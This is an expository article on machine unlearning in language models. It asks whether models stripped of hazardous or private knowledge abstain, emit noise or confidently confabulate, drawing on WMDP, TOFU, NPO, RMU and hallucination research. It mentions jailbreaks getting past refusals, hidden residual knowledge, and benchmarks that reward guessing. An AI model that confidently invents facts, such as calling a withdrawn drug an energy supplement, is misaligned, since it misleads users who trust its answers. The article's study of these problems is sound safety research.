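# Whether Unlearned Hazardous Knowledge Turns into Confident Confabulation

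## Removing knowledge from a language model, and what can come after

Machine unlearning means changing a trained language model so that chosen data or knowledge no longer affects its output. The target might be one person's records, a copyrighted novel, or the part of virology that would help someone build a weapon. Researchers have mostly judged the result by whether the model still gives the old answer. But a model that has lost the answer still responds to the question, and its response can be "I don't know," gibberish, or a fluent, specific falsehood. The old answer may also reappear when the user asks in a different way.

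### How a model holds a fact

A language model is a large network of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turns text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. If a model completes "The Golden Gate Bridge is in" with "San Francisco", it does so because training has set the weights to give that continuation most of the probability, not because anything looks the fact up in a table.

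A language model does most of its computation in two kinds of layer. Attention layers carry information from one word of the text to another. Multilayer perceptrons, or MLP layers, then transform the result at each position. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) places the recall of facts in the MLP layers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which one pattern of activity represents "Golden Gate Bridge", another represents "in San Francisco", and a large weight between them makes the first activate the second.

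That picture is idealised, because real models represent far more features than they have neurons, so each feature is spread over many neurons. The location of facts also varies between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports experiments that blocked parts of various models. Factual recall depended mainly on early MLP layers in most GPT-type models and on early attention layers in most Qwen models, and two members of the Llama family differed from each other. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, built MLPs to hold a given set of facts and showed that they could edit a model's facts by swapping one such MLP for another. A model trained in the ordinary way has no part that can be removed so cleanly. To remove a fact from it, developers usually train it further and hope that this changes the right weights and no others.

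### Why developers want to remove knowledge

In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue for removing knowledge of hazardous biology from models. An AI assistant could help a would-be attacker past the bottlenecks in making a biological weapon. The main safeguard is to train the model to refuse harmful requests, but attackers can get round refusals with jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to defeat safety training. A model without the knowledge could not reveal it even after a successful jailbreak. The post *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM* likewise argues that if the worry is that a model has memorised facts useful for bioweapons, removing those facts from the weights solves the problem.

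Companies face legal pressure to remove personal data from their models. European data protection rules give people a right to have their data erased, so a company that trained a model on someone's records may have to remove those records' effect on the model. Copyright and licensing disputes create similar pressure.

These motives lead to different goals. A deletion request concerns particular documents, and the natural standard is a retrained reference, meaning a model trained from the start without them. A biosecurity team wants to remove a whole field of knowledge, whichever documents taught it, and has to decide where the field ends. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that only the deletion of a precisely specified set of data should be called "unlearning", and that removing a capability or training a model to refuse should go by other names. They have a point, since a method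 can succeed at one of these goals and fail at another. But the broad usage is so common in the literature that the practical remedy is to check which goal each result concerns.

### The forget set, the retain set and the objective

An unlearning method usually starts from two collections of text. The forget set holds the material to be removed, and the retain set holds material whose effect on the model should stay. In the textbook case, the retain set is the rest of the training data, but for a large model it is usually a much smaller sample. For biology, Li and colleagues used research papers as their forget set and general Wikipedia text as their retain set. They had also collected harmless biology texts to retain, but found that unlearning worked better without them, because training on text too close to the forget set made the model relearn the unwanted material. Without those texts,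 the model also lost a good deal of introductory virology.

Training then minimises a sum of two terms. In the form that Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, give, it is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_F}\big[\mathcal{L}_f(x,y;\theta)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_R}\big[\mathcal{L}_r(x,y;\theta)\big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $D_F$ for the forget set, $D_R$ for the retain set, and $x$ and $y$ for a question and its answer. The forget loss $\mathcal{L}_f$ is low when the model has moved away from the forget set in whatever way the method prescribes. The retain loss $\mathcal{L}_r$ is low when the model still handles the retain set as before. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance: too small, and the model loses abilities nobody wanted to touch; too large, and the old knowledge stays put.

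The formula doesn't specify what the model should say in place of the old answer, which depends on the forget loss. Some methods only make the old answer unlikely, and some scramble the model's internal activity on forget-set text, but neither kind specifies a new answer. Others train the model on a replacement, which may be "I don't know" or a made-up alternative.

### Two benchmarks

Much of the evidence comes from two public tests. WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the benchmark by Li and colleagues, consists of multiple-choice questions with four options, so guessing scores 25%. To avoid publishing dangerous knowledge, specialists wrote questions about knowledge that precedes, neighbours or is a component of it, and other experts then removed anything sensitive. Li and colleagues checked this proxy against 122 biosecurity questions they had withheld as too sensitive, and the two models they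 tried scored about the same on both sets before and after unlearning. Gu and colleagues measured 64.7% on WMDP-Bio for Zephyr-7B, a small open model, before any unlearning. A score near 25% afterwards counts as success, although the test measures only which letter the model picks, not what it would write in answer to an open question.

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), short for "a task of fictitious unlearning", tests unlearning for privacy. It contains 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers train a model on all 4,000 pairs and then try to make it forget two, ten or twenty of the authors (1%, 5% or 10%). Because the authors do not exist, no real person's privacy is at stake, and the model cannot have read about them anywhere else. Training a comparison model that never saw the forgotten authors also takes little compute, whereas doing the same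 for the biology a large model has absorbed from the whole internet is infeasible. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models.

### What the model says and what it still holds

Gu and colleagues use the drug rofecoxib to illustrate how a model may answer after unlearning. Rofecoxib is an anti-inflammatory painkiller that selectively inhibits the enzyme COX-2. According to the drug database of NCATS, a US government research centre, regulators approved it in 1999 as Vioxx, and its maker, Merck, later withdrew it because of a severe risk to the heart. Before unlearning, a model asked about rofecoxib correctly described it as a COX-2 drug for pain and inflammation. Afterwards, depending on the method, it answered with "Sorry, I don't know", a row of asterisks, or "A tasty supplement for energy".

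"Sorry, I don't know" is an abstention, in which the model declines to answer or says that it does not know. The asterisks are noise, which is empty, repetitive or meaningless output that contains no claim. Noise can also affect subjects that nobody meant to remove. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025), one unlearned model answered a question about edible mushrooms by repeating the word "here", and another began a sentence about catching butterflies but then produced fragments of a numbered list. The energy supplement answer is a confabulation, which is a fluent, specific and false answer given with no sign of doubt, and it is the only one of the three that could lead somebody to swallow the drug.

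The unlearning method, and even small changes within one method, can change the kind of answer a model gives. *Confess What You Know* (2026) asked models from several unlearning runs the same question about an invented TOFU author. Some still gave the old fact, one produced degenerate repetition, one named a wrong attribute and one expressed uncertainty.

None of these answers shows whether the knowledge is still in the model. It may be absent, or it may be residual, meaning it is still in the weights and can show under other questions or after further changes to the model. Residual knowledge is masked when a learned refusal or a learned false answer covers it. The examples below show how these combinations would look for rofecoxib. The opening answers are the ones Gu and colleagues report, and the rest is what each state would imply.

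| Answer to a question about rofecoxib | If the knowledge is absent | If the knowledge is residual |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention: "Sorry, I don't know" | Multiple-choice questions about the drug come out near chance | The model refuses in conversation but picks the right option well above chance |
| Noise: a row of asterisks | Other wordings bring more noise, or guesses | The correct description returns after later changes to the model |
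| Confabulation: "A tasty supplement for energy" | A repeated question brings the same invention or a new one | A repeated question brings back the COX-2 painkiller |

Published results bear most of this out. For abstention, Gu and colleagues trained the open model Llama-3-8B to say that it does not know. Its refusals rose from 6% to 15% of questions on the forget set, while its score on WMDP-Bio barely changed, from 71.1% to 70.7%. They also steered a Zephyr model towards refusing after another method had scrambled its internal activity on the forget set. That model refused about 61% of the questions and scored 30.6%, so most of the knowledge was at least inaccessible to the test. A user could not have told from a single refusal which of the two models had produced it.

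Gibberish is just as ambiguous. A model whose weights have been replaced with random numbers produces gibberish and contains no knowledge. Li and colleagues got only gibberish when they attacked one of their unlearned models with an automated jailbreak, and they took this as a sign that the knowledge was hard to recover. But *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) found that unlearned models could give nonsensical output and still regain the capability later.

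The clearest evidence that models confabulate without any knowledge of a subject comes from Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024), in *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*. They questioned models that had never been trained on the forgotten TOFU authors, and had another language model judge whether the answers were sensible and fitted the question. Between 97% and 100% of the answers met both criteria. By contrast, Gu and colleagues found that a second query about rofecoxib could produce either another hallucination or the original, correct answer.

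A recoverable trace is therefore a fact about the model's internal state, not a fourth kind of answer, and it can be present whether the model abstains, produces noise or confabulates. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reserves "confabulation" for falsehoods that fill a real gap in knowledge, and uses "semantic illusion" for a wrong answer from a model that can answer correctly elsewhere without further training. This distinction is sensible, but applying it requires knowing whether the model still has the knowledge, which is the point in dispute after unlearning. It is safer to use "confabulation" to describe only what the user sees.

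It is also harder to show that knowledge is gone than to show that some remains. One correct answer that the model could not have guessed proves that something is left, while any number of failures may only mean that nobody asked the right question. Removal does seem to happen, at least for simple material. Aghyad Deeb and a co-author tested unlearning on randomly generated pairs of names and birthdays. In a correction to *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, they report that they could no longer recover the facts after fixing a fault in the dataset. They also suspect that invented facts added by fine-tuning (a short round of extra training) may be a poor guide to unlearning in general. If so, that is a reason for caution about TOFU, which uses fine-tuning to teach the model about invented authors.

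A model can also answer correctly without having retained the unlearned knowledge. The ending "-coxib" marks a drug as a COX-2 inhibitor, so a model that had never read about rofecoxib could still infer from the name that it treats pain and inflammation. Yoon and colleagues note more generally that a model retrained without the forget set may still give partly correct answers.

### Two senses of "confident"

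An answer can be confident in two senses. It can be worded without doubt, as in "A tasty supplement for energy", which contains no "perhaps" or "I think". The model can also give the answer with high probability, so that the same answer comes back each time someone samples a response. The definition of confabulation requires only the first kind of confidence. A reader can judge the wording from a single reply, but judging the probability requires sampling many times or looking at the model's internal numbers.

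The usual measure of how widely a model spreads its probability across tokens is entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th possible token. If one token has a probability of 99% and another has the remaining 1%, the entropy is about 0.08 bits. If ten tokens are equally likely, it is about 3.3 bits. Entropy is only a rough guide to uncertainty, since a model may spread its probability over several phrasings of the same claim.

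Suppose one model calls rofecoxib an energy supplement in 99 samples out of 100, while another calls it a supplement, then an antihistamine, then a fabric dye. Both answer in flat declarative sentences and sound equally sure, but only the first is confident in the sense of assigning high probability to one answer. A model can also sound unsure and still give the same response every time, such as "It may be a supplement, but I am not certain" or "I don't know."

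Unlearned models can also assign very high probability to meaningless output. Gu and colleagues measured the entropy of the first token that unlearned models produced on WMDP-Bio questions. Entropy was very low for methods that push down the probability of the old answer, because the models put nearly all their probability on a few tokens, often rare or irrelevant ones.

Training can set the certainty of a model's probabilities separately from the confidence of its wording. Mekala and colleagues taught models substitute answers to forget-set questions. Models taught one substitute per question tended to repeat it with certainty, which the researchers regard as a misinformation problem. Models taught several spread their probability across them, though each was still a plausible, plainly worded answer. The researchers suggest that a developer could then filter out low-certainty responses before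 users see them. Such a filter needs access to the model's probabilities, and it would miss the energy supplement answer if the model had memorized that single substitute.

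## How models answer about things they never learned

If an unlearning method worked perfectly, the model would be like one that had never read about the subject. Researchers therefore define success by comparing the model with the retrained reference. We can learn how a model would answer after perfect removal by looking at how models answer questions about subjects they never learned.

### The retrained reference

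Training involves chance, since the starting weights and the order of the data vary from run to run. Two runs on the same data give somewhat different models, so the standard compares all the models that each procedure might produce. In the general form that Yoon and colleagues give, with $D$ for the training data and $D_F$ for the forget set, it is

$$\Theta_R \sim \mathrm{Train}(D \setminus D_F), \qquad \mathrm{Dist}\big(P(\Theta'),\,P(\Theta_R)\big) \le \tau$$

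Here $\Theta'$ is the model after unlearning, $\Theta_R$ is a model retrained on everything except the forget set, and $P$ is the probability distribution over the models a procedure can produce. $\mathrm{Dist}$ is a chosen measure of the difference between two distributions, and $\tau$ is the largest difference the developer will accept. Exact unlearning requires the two distributions to be identical. Developers can rarely achieve that with a large model, so most work allows a small difference.

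One popular definition of unlearning comes from differential privacy, a mathematical framework for limiting what a computation reveals about any single record. It requires that the probability of any outcome after unlearning be at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times its probability after retraining, plus a small allowance $\delta$, and vice versa. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, no outcome can be more than about 10.5% more likely after one procedure than after the other.

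Researchers can also compare the answers of unlearned and retrained models instead of their weights. Suppose models retrained without any text about rofecoxib guess from the name that it is a painkiller in 40 answers out of 100, and invent some other use in the remaining 60. An unlearned model should then give both kinds of answer at about the same rates. A model that always replies "I don't know" would fail this test, even if that reply is sensible.

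When retraining is too expensive, Yoon and colleagues ask researchers to name a substitute and state what it approximates. The substitute might be a copy of the model saved before it was trained on the forget set, or a smaller model retrained without that data.

### Should a perfectly unlearned model admit ignorance?

Yoon and colleagues judge an unlearned model by whether it behaves like one retrained without the forget set, so a made-up answer can be the right result. They argue that a model without the evidence for an answer may produce a plausible wrong one, and that such hallucinations are an expected consequence of removing information. They treat getting the model to abstain as a separate goal, which they class as policy. By the same reasoning, if a fact also appears in documents outside the forget set, the unlearned model should be able to state it, because the retrained model can.

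Others think that good unlearning includes admitting ignorance. Yoon and colleagues set out this view and cite Yuan and colleagues for the worry behind it, that removing information can make a model hallucinate more. A company that deletes data to comply with the law or keep its users' trust may achieve neither if the model then invents things about the deleted subject. At least one leading developer, OpenAI, wants its models to admit ignorance in general. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, note that OpenAI ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one.

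Part of this disagreement is about what "unlearning" means, and Yoon and colleagues decline to say which goal is better. But the choice affects how researchers interpret an experiment. If a model retrained without the forget set would have guessed at questions about it, then an unlearned model that confabulates meets the retraining standard, while one that refuses every such question fails. Researchers who require honesty would reverse those scores.

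Mekala and colleagues take a position in between. They aim for a model that behaves like the retrained one, and they expect any usable model to give plausible answers about names it has never seen, even if it hallucinates them. But they leave open whether an unlearned model should say "I don't know" instead, and they would like it to be less confident in its hallucinated answers than the retrained model is.

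### Plausible answers about authors the model never saw

TOFU's questions are about invented authors, which makes it possible to check how a retrained model answers. Mekala and colleagues scored such models with a measure they call Forget Utility and found that 97% to 100% of the answers were sensible. A second language model, GPT-4o mini, reads each question about a forgotten author together with the answer and gives a score of 0 or 1. An answer scores 0 if it is gibberish, contradicts the question or fails to address it, for instance by changing the author's name. Any other answer scores 1, and Forget Utility is the average score.

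The table gives their results for three unlearning methods on Llama-2-7b-chat, an open model from Meta. NPO (negative preference optimization) trains the model against its old answer. IdkPO does the same and also trains it towards replies such as "I don't know". AltPO, their own method, trains it towards invented alternatives. Forget quality, TOFU's main measure, shows how closely each model's probabilities for true and false answers match those of the retrained model. It is a p-value, the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two models behaved alike, and a value above 0.05 counts as success on TOFU.

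| Model | Forget quality, 10% of authors forgotten | Forget Utility, 10% | Forget Utility, 5% | Forget Utility, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | below 0.001 | 100% | 97% | 90% |
| Retrained reference | 1.0 | 100% | 98% | 97% |
| NPO | 0.68 | 20% | 35% | 65% |
| IdkPO | 0.37 | 65% | 66% | 100% |
| AltPO | 0.74 | 86% | 83% | 83% |

With 10% of the authors forgotten, NPO comfortably passed TOFU's test, but only a fifth of its answers made sense. When asked for the profession of one author's father, an NPO model produced a string of word fragments and punctuation. An ablation table in the same paper, which compares variants of the methods, lists 52% for NPO on this split and doesn't explain the difference. That is still far below the retrained model's score. The gap was similar for Llama-3.2-3B, a newer and smaller model, where the retrained version scored 99% and NPO scored 26%.

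A model can match the retrained reference on one measure and differ sharply from it on another. Forget quality depends on the probabilities a model gives to sentences the researchers wrote in advance, so it doesn't test what the model writes itself. Mekala and colleagues also ran the same kind of statistical test on the models' own text, scored by a gibberish detector, and NPO's p-value fell from 0.68 to about $10^{-13}$. Any claim that a model is "indistinguishable from retraining" therefore needs to include the measure used.

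Forget Utility is also limited because it measures plausibility rather than truth, and the judge doesn't see the correct answer. On the largest split, the model that retained its knowledge of every author and the model never trained on the forgotten authors both scored 100%. Coherent refusals also score 1. In the examples Mekala and colleagues gave the judge, an answer that supplies a made-up person's sex, birth date and birthplace passes, while a fluent answer that adds two letters to a surname fails.

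The score of 97% to 100% thus rules out noise, but it can't by itself distinguish confabulation from abstention. The way TOFU models are trained gives a better reason to think that the retrained models confabulated. Even with a tenth of the authors left out, the retrained model is trained on 3,600 question-and-answer pairs about the other 180. It learns facts about those authors, but it also learns to give a specific answer to every question about an author, so it will probably do the same for authors who weren't in its training data.

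Forget Utility doesn't measure confidence either, so Mekala and colleagues measured it separately, as the probability a model gives to its own responses about the forgotten authors. It was 0.99 for the model that knew them and 0.89 for the retrained model, a surprisingly small drop for a model that had never learned about them. Some of that 0.89 probably comes from words that carry no new fact, such as a name copied from the question, so it doesn't mean the model was 89% certain about a birthplace or a parent's job. NPO models scored lower, at 0.58, but Mekala and colleagues point out that this often meant low confidence in nonsensical responses.

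The models in TOFU were trained on thousands of answered questions and, judging by the format, no unanswered ones. TOFU therefore shows how models with that training respond to questions about things they never learned. Whether other models would respond the same way depends on why models guess.

### Why training produces guesses

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates (3 July, 15 June and 1 January), all wrong because Kalai was born in the autumn.

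Their explanation begins with pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token of a huge body of text. The model learns that a date follows "was born on". If the text never mentions a certain person's birthday, the model has learned to answer with a date but not which date is correct, and any date it gives will be wrong about 364 times in 365.

The 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues contains a proof that this happens even when the training text has no errors. It turns writing into a sorting task. Take a collection of texts of which half are valid and half are random errors, and call a text valid if the model gives it more than a certain small probability. The rate at which the model itself generates errors then obeys

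$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ ("is it valid") is the share of texts that this procedure sorts wrongly. $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of possible valid and erroneous texts, and their ratio is tiny when there are many ways to be wrong. The last term, $\delta$, which is unrelated to the allowance in the privacy formula, measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of the training text. Pretraining tends to keep it small. No procedure can sort true birthdays from false ones for a person who is absent from the data, so $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is large for such facts, and the rate of invented birthdays has to be large too.

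For arbitrary facts of this kind, Kalai and colleagues derive a rule of thumb that a pretrained model's hallucination rate should be at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The rule draws on a statistical method, due to Alan Turing, that uses the items seen once in a sample to estimate how much the sample has missed. By contrast, models rarely invent a country's capital, since every capital appears many times in the data.

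Perfect unlearning would leave a model as if it had never seen a person's birthday, so the proof applies fairly directly to personal data. It applies less directly to a whole field such as virology, because a model can learn some of the field's regularities from related subjects, just as it can infer that a drug is a painkiller from a name ending in "-coxib". The proof also covers only pretraining. Developers then train models further, partly to reduce hallucination, and this can teach a model to decline to answer.

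Kalai and colleagues blame scoring for the guessing that remains. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability $p$ of being right, a guess earns $p$ points on average and an abstention earns none, so guessing always pays. If a wrong answer costs $L$ points, a guess earns $p - (1-p)L$, and this is positive only when

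$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

Guessing is worthwhile only above 50% certainty if a wrong answer loses one point, and only above 90% if it loses nine. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal. Since developers choose between versions of a model partly by benchmark scores, they may unintentionally select for guessing.

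An experiment from the same paper shows how strong this pressure can be. The researchers put 4,326 short factual questions to four leading models of late 2025. They then added a safeguard in which the model answered twice, compared its answers, and abstained if they disagreed. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the share of correct answers fell from 71% to 61%. Its scores under a one-point penalty for each wrong answer imply that the share of wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9%. Most users would prefer the version with the safeguard, but a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would place it lower.

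The researchers also tried stating the scoring rule in the question. The more credit the rule gave for abstaining, the more often the models abstained, even though their knowledge hadn't changed. They still guessed too much. With penalties of three or nine points, all four models scored below zero and would have done better by abstaining on every question.

### How a model registers an unfamiliar name

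To abstain at the right moments, a model needs some internal sign that it lacks the answer. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such a sign in Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate features, most of them inactive at any moment. They sorted basketball players, films, cities and songs into those the model could recall facts about and those it got entirely wrong. Some features were active almost only on the familiar names, and others almost only on the unfamiliar ones. For example, the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" activated a feature for familiar names, while the nonexistent "Turquoise Submarine" activated one for unfamiliar names.

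Ferrando and colleagues then tested how changing these features affected the model's answers to 100 questions about unfamiliar names. When they strengthened the unfamiliar-name feature in the 2-billion-parameter chat model, it refused nearly every time, and the same change made it refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. The model refused much less often when they altered its weights so that it could no longer produce the feature. Strengthening the familiar-name feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but in one example it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama-3.1-8B.

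They had found these features in the base model, before its training as a chat assistant. This suggests that a signal for what the model knows already existed, and that chat training connected it to declining to answer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported a compatible result in 2025. Its own study of hallucinations found that Claude declines to answer by default. If so, something has to override that default before Claude answers, and a signal that the name is familiar is an obvious candidate.

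This account implies that an unlearned model could behave differently from a retrained one even if both lacked exactly the same facts. The retrained model was never trained on the name, so its signal for unfamiliar names should be active, and it would decline to answer if it had the habit of declining. If unlearning removed the facts but left the name familiar, the unlearned model would resemble the one that Ferrando and colleagues induced to describe Wilson Brown, and it would be more likely to confabulate. Their experiments don't test this prediction because they used only ordinary models.

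### How much current models differ

The firm Artificial Analysis tests how often leading models guess when they don't know. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, models answer factual questions from fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. What the firm calls the hallucination rate leaves out every question the model gets right:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

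This comes closer to measuring confabulation than Forget Utility does, because a wrong answer raises the rate and an abstention lowers it. But a wrong answer counts the same whether or not the model expressed doubt.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate in autumn 2026, at 4%, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its maximum effort setting. The two versions have somewhat different questions, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is wide. If two models each failed to answer 40 out of 100 questions correctly, a 51% rate would mean about 20 wrong answers, and a 4% rate would mean fewer than two.

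The most accurate model does not necessarily hallucinate the least. On the newer version of the test, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 gave the largest share of correct answers, 68%, but Artificial Analysis found lower hallucination rates for at least three other models, including both Geminis. Hallucination rates can also change between generations of a company's models. OpenAI's rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for the later GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. When it launched the test a year earlier, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer a difficult question correctly.

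Ignorance alone doesn't determine what a model says. The formula for the retrained reference allows for this through the term $\mathrm{Train}$, which covers everything the developer does to the model, including any training in when to decline. Yoon and colleagues are right that confabulation can follow from perfect removal, but it doesn't have to. If Google retrained Gemini 4 Argon without one subject and changed nothing else, the new model would hardly ever give a wrong answer about that subject, provided it treated the subject like the other gaps in its knowledge. An unlearning method that left Argon confabulating about the subject would then fail both the retraining standard and the honesty standard. GPT-6 Astra, retrained in the same way, would probably invent an answer about half the time, so an unlearning method that made it abstain every time would add a behaviour that retraining would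 not have produced.

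## Methods that remove an answer without supplying another

Most standard unlearning methods specify what the model should stop saying but not what it should say instead. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, call this "untargeted" unlearning and warn that the resulting model's responses are unpredictable. Training against the old answer and scrambling the model's internal activity can both bring a WMDP-Bio score close to chance, but the resulting models tend to give different kinds of reply.

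### Training against the old answer

Ordinary training changes a model's weights in small steps, each of which makes the training text a little more probable. Gradient ascent runs this procedure backwards on the forget set, in the hope of undoing what the model learned there. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, write its loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_F}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

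where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives the old answer $y$ to the question $x$. Training lowers the loss, and so lowers that probability.

This loss has no lower bound. Each tenfold cut in the probability of the old answer lowers the loss by about 2.3, whether the cut is from 10% to 1% or from one in a million to one in ten million. Training therefore keeps changing the weights long after the model has stopped giving the answer. Zhang and colleagues show with a simple classifier that the gradient from an example the model already gets wrong stays about the same size at every step, so the weights drift away at a steady speed. They call the result "catastrophic collapse". When they made a model forget 5% of the TOFU authors by gradient ascent alone, its general usefulness soon fell to zero. The model briefly came closer to matching the retrained reference, then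 moved away from it and ended up writing gibberish.

Researchers usually add a retain term to slow the damage, and the combination often goes by the name GradDiff. NPO, which Zhang and colleagues introduced, changes the forget loss itself. It comes from preference training, in which a developer shows the model pairs of answers and trains it towards the preferred one and away from the rejected one. NPO treats the old answer as rejected and has no preferred answer at all:

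$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_F}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before unlearning, and $\beta$ is a number the developer chooses. If $r$ is the ratio of the answer's new probability to its old one, each step of NPO equals a step of gradient ascent multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. That factor is 1 at the start, when $r = 1$, and shrinks as the model forgets. Once the answer is a hundred times less likely than before, the factor is about 0.02 with $\beta = 1$ but still 0.77 with $\beta = 0.1$, so the smaller $\beta$ delays the slowdown considerably. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

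Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, NPO moves toward collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent does. In their TOFU experiments, NPO also produced more sensible text and was the first method to give reasonable results when the model had to forget half or more of the authors. The NPO loss approaches zero as the ratio approaches zero and can go no lower, so Gu and colleagues are wrong to state that NPO inherits the unbounded growth of gradient ascent. They object more convincingly that a model can lower either loss by making unrelated tokens more probable, because this also makes the old answer less probable.

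A retain term rewards good answers about other subjects, but training on the forget set still only penalizes the original answers without supplying replacements. Mekala and colleagues blame this lack of guidance for the nonsense that NPO models often produce.

### Where the lost probability goes

A model's probabilities for the next token always add up to 100%, so any probability that the old answer loses has to go somewhere else. Suppose that a model completes "Rofecoxib is a" with "painkiller" 90% of the time, with "analgesic" 6% of the time, and with various other words in the remaining 4%. Now suppose that unlearning drives "painkiller" to almost zero and leaves the other words in the same proportions to one another. "Analgesic" then rises to 60%, because it had 6 of the 10 points that were left. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* derives the general rule, in which the runner-up's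 new probability is

$$p_s' = \frac{p_s}{1 - p_t}$$

where $p_t$ is the old probability of the forgotten token and $p_s$ that of the runner-up. As *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) points out, the model has then forgotten a word and kept the idea.

If the second most likely word had been "supplement", the same calculation would have produced a fluent but false answer. The loss does not distinguish between the two cases, so whether the user gets the old fact in new words or a confabulation depends on the probabilities the model already assigned to the alternatives.

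Further training can also remove the second most likely answer. *ReLearn* (2025) describes a "probability seesaw" in models that spread their probability over several candidate tokens. In a Llama-2 model, NPO pushed down the top candidate, and the second took its place. Gradient ascent pushed down the likely candidates one after another, until the probability landed on random tokens. A Gemma model initially put nearly all its probability on one token. Unlearning spread that probability fairly evenly over random tokens because there was no strong second candidate.

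The rule that the other tokens keep their proportions is an approximation. In the simplest case, where training adjusts the tokens' scores directly, each penalty step also raises every other token's score in proportion to its current probability. If the penalised token is down to 1% and two others stand at 50% and 30%, one step of size 1 raises their scores by 0.5 and 0.3, and the ratio between their probabilities grows from 1.67 to 2.04. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses the term "squeezing effect" for this shift of probability from unlikely outputs to the one that was already most likely. The effect is strongest when the penalised output is already rare, as it is when gradient ascent continues after suppressing the answer.

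The same loss can thus produce a paraphrase of the old fact, a plausible falsehood or a string of random tokens. Yuan and colleagues give examples from a Llama-2 model after it had unlearned 10% of the TOFU authors. They asked it for memorable books by an invented author, Takashi Nakamura. After gradient ascent with an ordinary retain term, the model repeated "Nak", and with a different retain term it produced a fragment of a Cyrillic word. After NPO, it wrote a fluent paragraph that misspelled the author's surname and mixed two of the correct titles with two made-up titles that a reader who did not know the author could not have identified as false.

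*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) reports similarly mixed answers from models trained with SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO. When asked about TOFU authors, the models kept fragments of the correct answer or added implausible details.

### Scrambling the model's internal activity

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) ignores the model's answers during training and works on its activations instead. These are the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token and passes to the next layer. Li and colleagues, who introduced the method together with WMDP, pick one early layer and a random direction. Training then pushes the layer's activations on forget-set text towards that direction:

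$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_F}\left[\frac{1}{L(x)}\sum_{t\in x}\big\lVert M_\theta(t) - c\,u\big\rVert_2^2\right]$$

$M_\theta(t)$ is the activation at token $t$, and $L(x)$ is the number of tokens in the text $x$. The unit vector $u$ has a random direction that stays fixed throughout training, and the number $c$ scales it. The loss is the average squared distance between the activations and the arbitrary target $cu$.

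A second term holds the activations on retain-set text where they were before:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_R}\left[\frac{1}{L(x)}\sum_{t\in x}\big\lVert M_\theta(t) - M_{\mathrm{frozen}}(t)\big\rVert_2^2\right]$$

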